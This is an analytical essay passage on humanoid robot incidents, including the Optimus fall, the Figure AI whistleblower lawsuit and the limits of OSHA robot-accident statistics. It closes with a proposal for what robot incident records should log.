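None of these reports establishes that a text-trained agent was in control. A robot can dance or kick by replaying a recorded routine while a separate controller keeps it balanced, without using a language model. A person may also be operating it remotely. After Optimus fell in Miami, people questioned how autonomous it was. If someone was steering it, the fall is no evidence about an AI model's judgement. The OECD counts the Beijing crashes as AI incidents, but its definition of an AI system is much broader than text-trained agents.

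It is also unclear how often a better understanding of people would have helped. A robot that falls over needs better balance, and spectators need to stand beyond the reach of a fall. A robot that repeats a kicking routine needs a barrier, or a sensor that stops it when a child comes close. The hug in Xi'an is harder to classify. The robot may have misread the student's intentions and taken their approach as an invitation, or its arms may equally have closed as part of the routine while the student was in the way, and the two would look the same on video.

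In factories, a low number of injuries mostly shows that people have kept away from the robots. OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO* quotes Peggy Johnson, the chief executive of Agility Robotics, as saying that for now "all humanoids have to work within a work cell." The Journal's example was an auto-parts plant where Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage. Spectators at public shows have been much closer to humanoids, with less protection.

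### The lawsuit against Figure

Figure AI is a Californian company that makes humanoid robots for factories and homes. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns. This dispute concerns a text-trained agent more directly than the filmed malfunctions do, because Figure's robots run Helix, the company's own vision-language-action model.

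Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports Gruendel's claim that in a July 2025 impact test, a robot moved at superhuman speed and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing next to it and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. According to the complaint, Figure had no system for tracking such near misses and largely abandoned a project to add an emergency stop button.

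Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. None of his claims had gone to trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

Even a verdict may not establish how dangerous the robots are. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) explains that California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. If a company dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, the law presumes retaliation unless the company rebuts it. Gruendel could therefore win without proving that his force measurements were right, and he could lose because of his work record even if they were.

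If the robot punched the refrigerator as alleged, the employee presumably thought it was safe to stand there. The published accounts don't establish what the robot sensed, or whether the movement came from Helix or from the software beneath it. Better theory of mind would help little if the arm malfunctioned. A separate limit on speed and force could help, unless the malfunction affected the limit too.

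Figure has published some results from homes. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 household trials (56%) in 30 homes where it had not trained. Like the success rate from the Mercedes-Benz pilot, this completion rate doesn't show how safe the robot was.

### What injury statistics leave out

Robots appear to cause very few deaths. The Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* reports that a search of OSHA records from 1984 to 2013 found 37 robot accidents, 27 of them fatal. It compares this with the total of 4,585 American workplace deaths in 2013 alone.

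That comparison shows that robots cause a small share of all workplace deaths, but it doesn't show that working near one is safe, because most workers never go near a robot. The figures also probably leave out many injuries, since robots are unlikely to have killed 73% of the people they injured. Deaths were probably almost always reported, while lesser injuries such as broken fingers often weren't.

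OSHA's more recent list both overcounts and undercounts robot accidents. It marks nine of its 20 accidents as fatal, but one of those workers died of natural causes. Only three of the other eight titles mention a robot, and two describe deaths involving machine rollers and a wind-up machine. The list also omits an accident on 5 February 2019, within the period it covers. In that accident, described in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, a worker had entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door.

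Calculating a rate also requires a denominator. The most useful one is the hours people spend within a robot's reach, which none of these sources reports. OSHA's technical manual cites an estimate of more than 2 million robots in workplaces worldwide at the end of 2018, but dividing American deaths by a worldwide count would be meaningless. The number of American robots would also be a poor denominator, because a robot that spends the year behind a fence exposes hardly anyone to danger.

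Without it, the makers' statement that they know of no serious injuries is hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 humanoids had each spent 100 hours within reach of a person, with no serious injury. By the 3/n rule used for handovers, the true rate could be as high as 3 per 100,000 hours. At that rate, someone who worked beside such a robot for 2,000 hours a year would have about a 6% chance of serious injury each year.

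The statistics also cannot separate text-trained robots from conventional ones. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* for a 1994 death describes a worker who was holding a robot's controls and apparently set it off by accident while bending over a wheel. The robot crushed him against the wheel. Besides this short description, the record lists an industry code and the worker's age, sex, occupation and injury, but it has no field for the type of controller. If a language model misinterpreted a spoken command today and caused the same accident, the fields would look the same, and only a careful investigator's description would reveal the difference.

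### What an incident record should hold

A useful record would let an investigator reconstruct the last few seconds before contact. Each item in the table would help answer a question the cases above leave open.

| What to record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| The type and version of each controller, and whether a person was steering | Was Optimus acting autonomously when it fell in Miami? |
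| Instructions to the model and its outputs, with times | Did a model choose the hug in Xi'an? |
| Original sensor data, and what the software inferred from it | Did any sensor detect the worker in 2018? |
| Every stop, limit and reset by the safety controller, and who cleared it | What restarted the robot at Ajin? |
| Speed, force, and the tool or object in the gripper | How hard did Figure's robot hit the refrigerator? |
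| Near misses, and hours spent within reach of people | How often do humanoids come close to injuring someone? |
| What the person expected the robot to do | Did the worker in 2018 think the arm would stay up? |

Logs need to include the original sensor data because a model's description of a scene may be wrong. If a VLM describes a table as empty and the robot hits a hand, investigators need the camera images to tell whether the model failed to recognise a visible hand or the hand was out of the camera's view, in which case a better model with the same camera would not have helped. The model's later explanation can't replace this evidence, since models can give fluent reasons for wrong answers.

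All the parts also need to share a clock. Suppose the planner's clock runs half a second ahead of the force sensor's. A log could then show the person pulling on a cup before the robot decided to let go, even though the decision came first. An investigator would conclude that the robot had responded to a pull when it had actually dropped the cup.

How often a robot's safety controller intervenes can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Two robots might each work for 1,000 hours without injuring anyone, while the safety controller stops one twice and the other 200 times. The controller may be preventing collisions that the second robot's planner should have avoided. If an update raised the number of stops from 2 to 200, that would be a good reason to withdraw the update, even if there were no injuries.

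Recording everything in a home would seriously invade people's privacy. The robot could instead keep the last minute of data in temporary memory and save it only after a contact, a stop or a near miss. It could also save the positions of people's bodies instead of the video, but then nobody could check whether the software had located them correctly. If the robot saves data only when it detects a near miss, it will not record the cases where it failed to detect the person, so people need an easy way to report those themselves.

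A company may be reluctant to keep records that could help someone sue it, so regulators or insurers would probably have to require those records. The hardest information to collect is what the person believed. The workers in the fatal accidents could not explain why they thought they were safe, so investigators had to guess. After a near miss, someone can ask the person the same day what they expected the robot to do and compare the answer with the robot's prediction about them.
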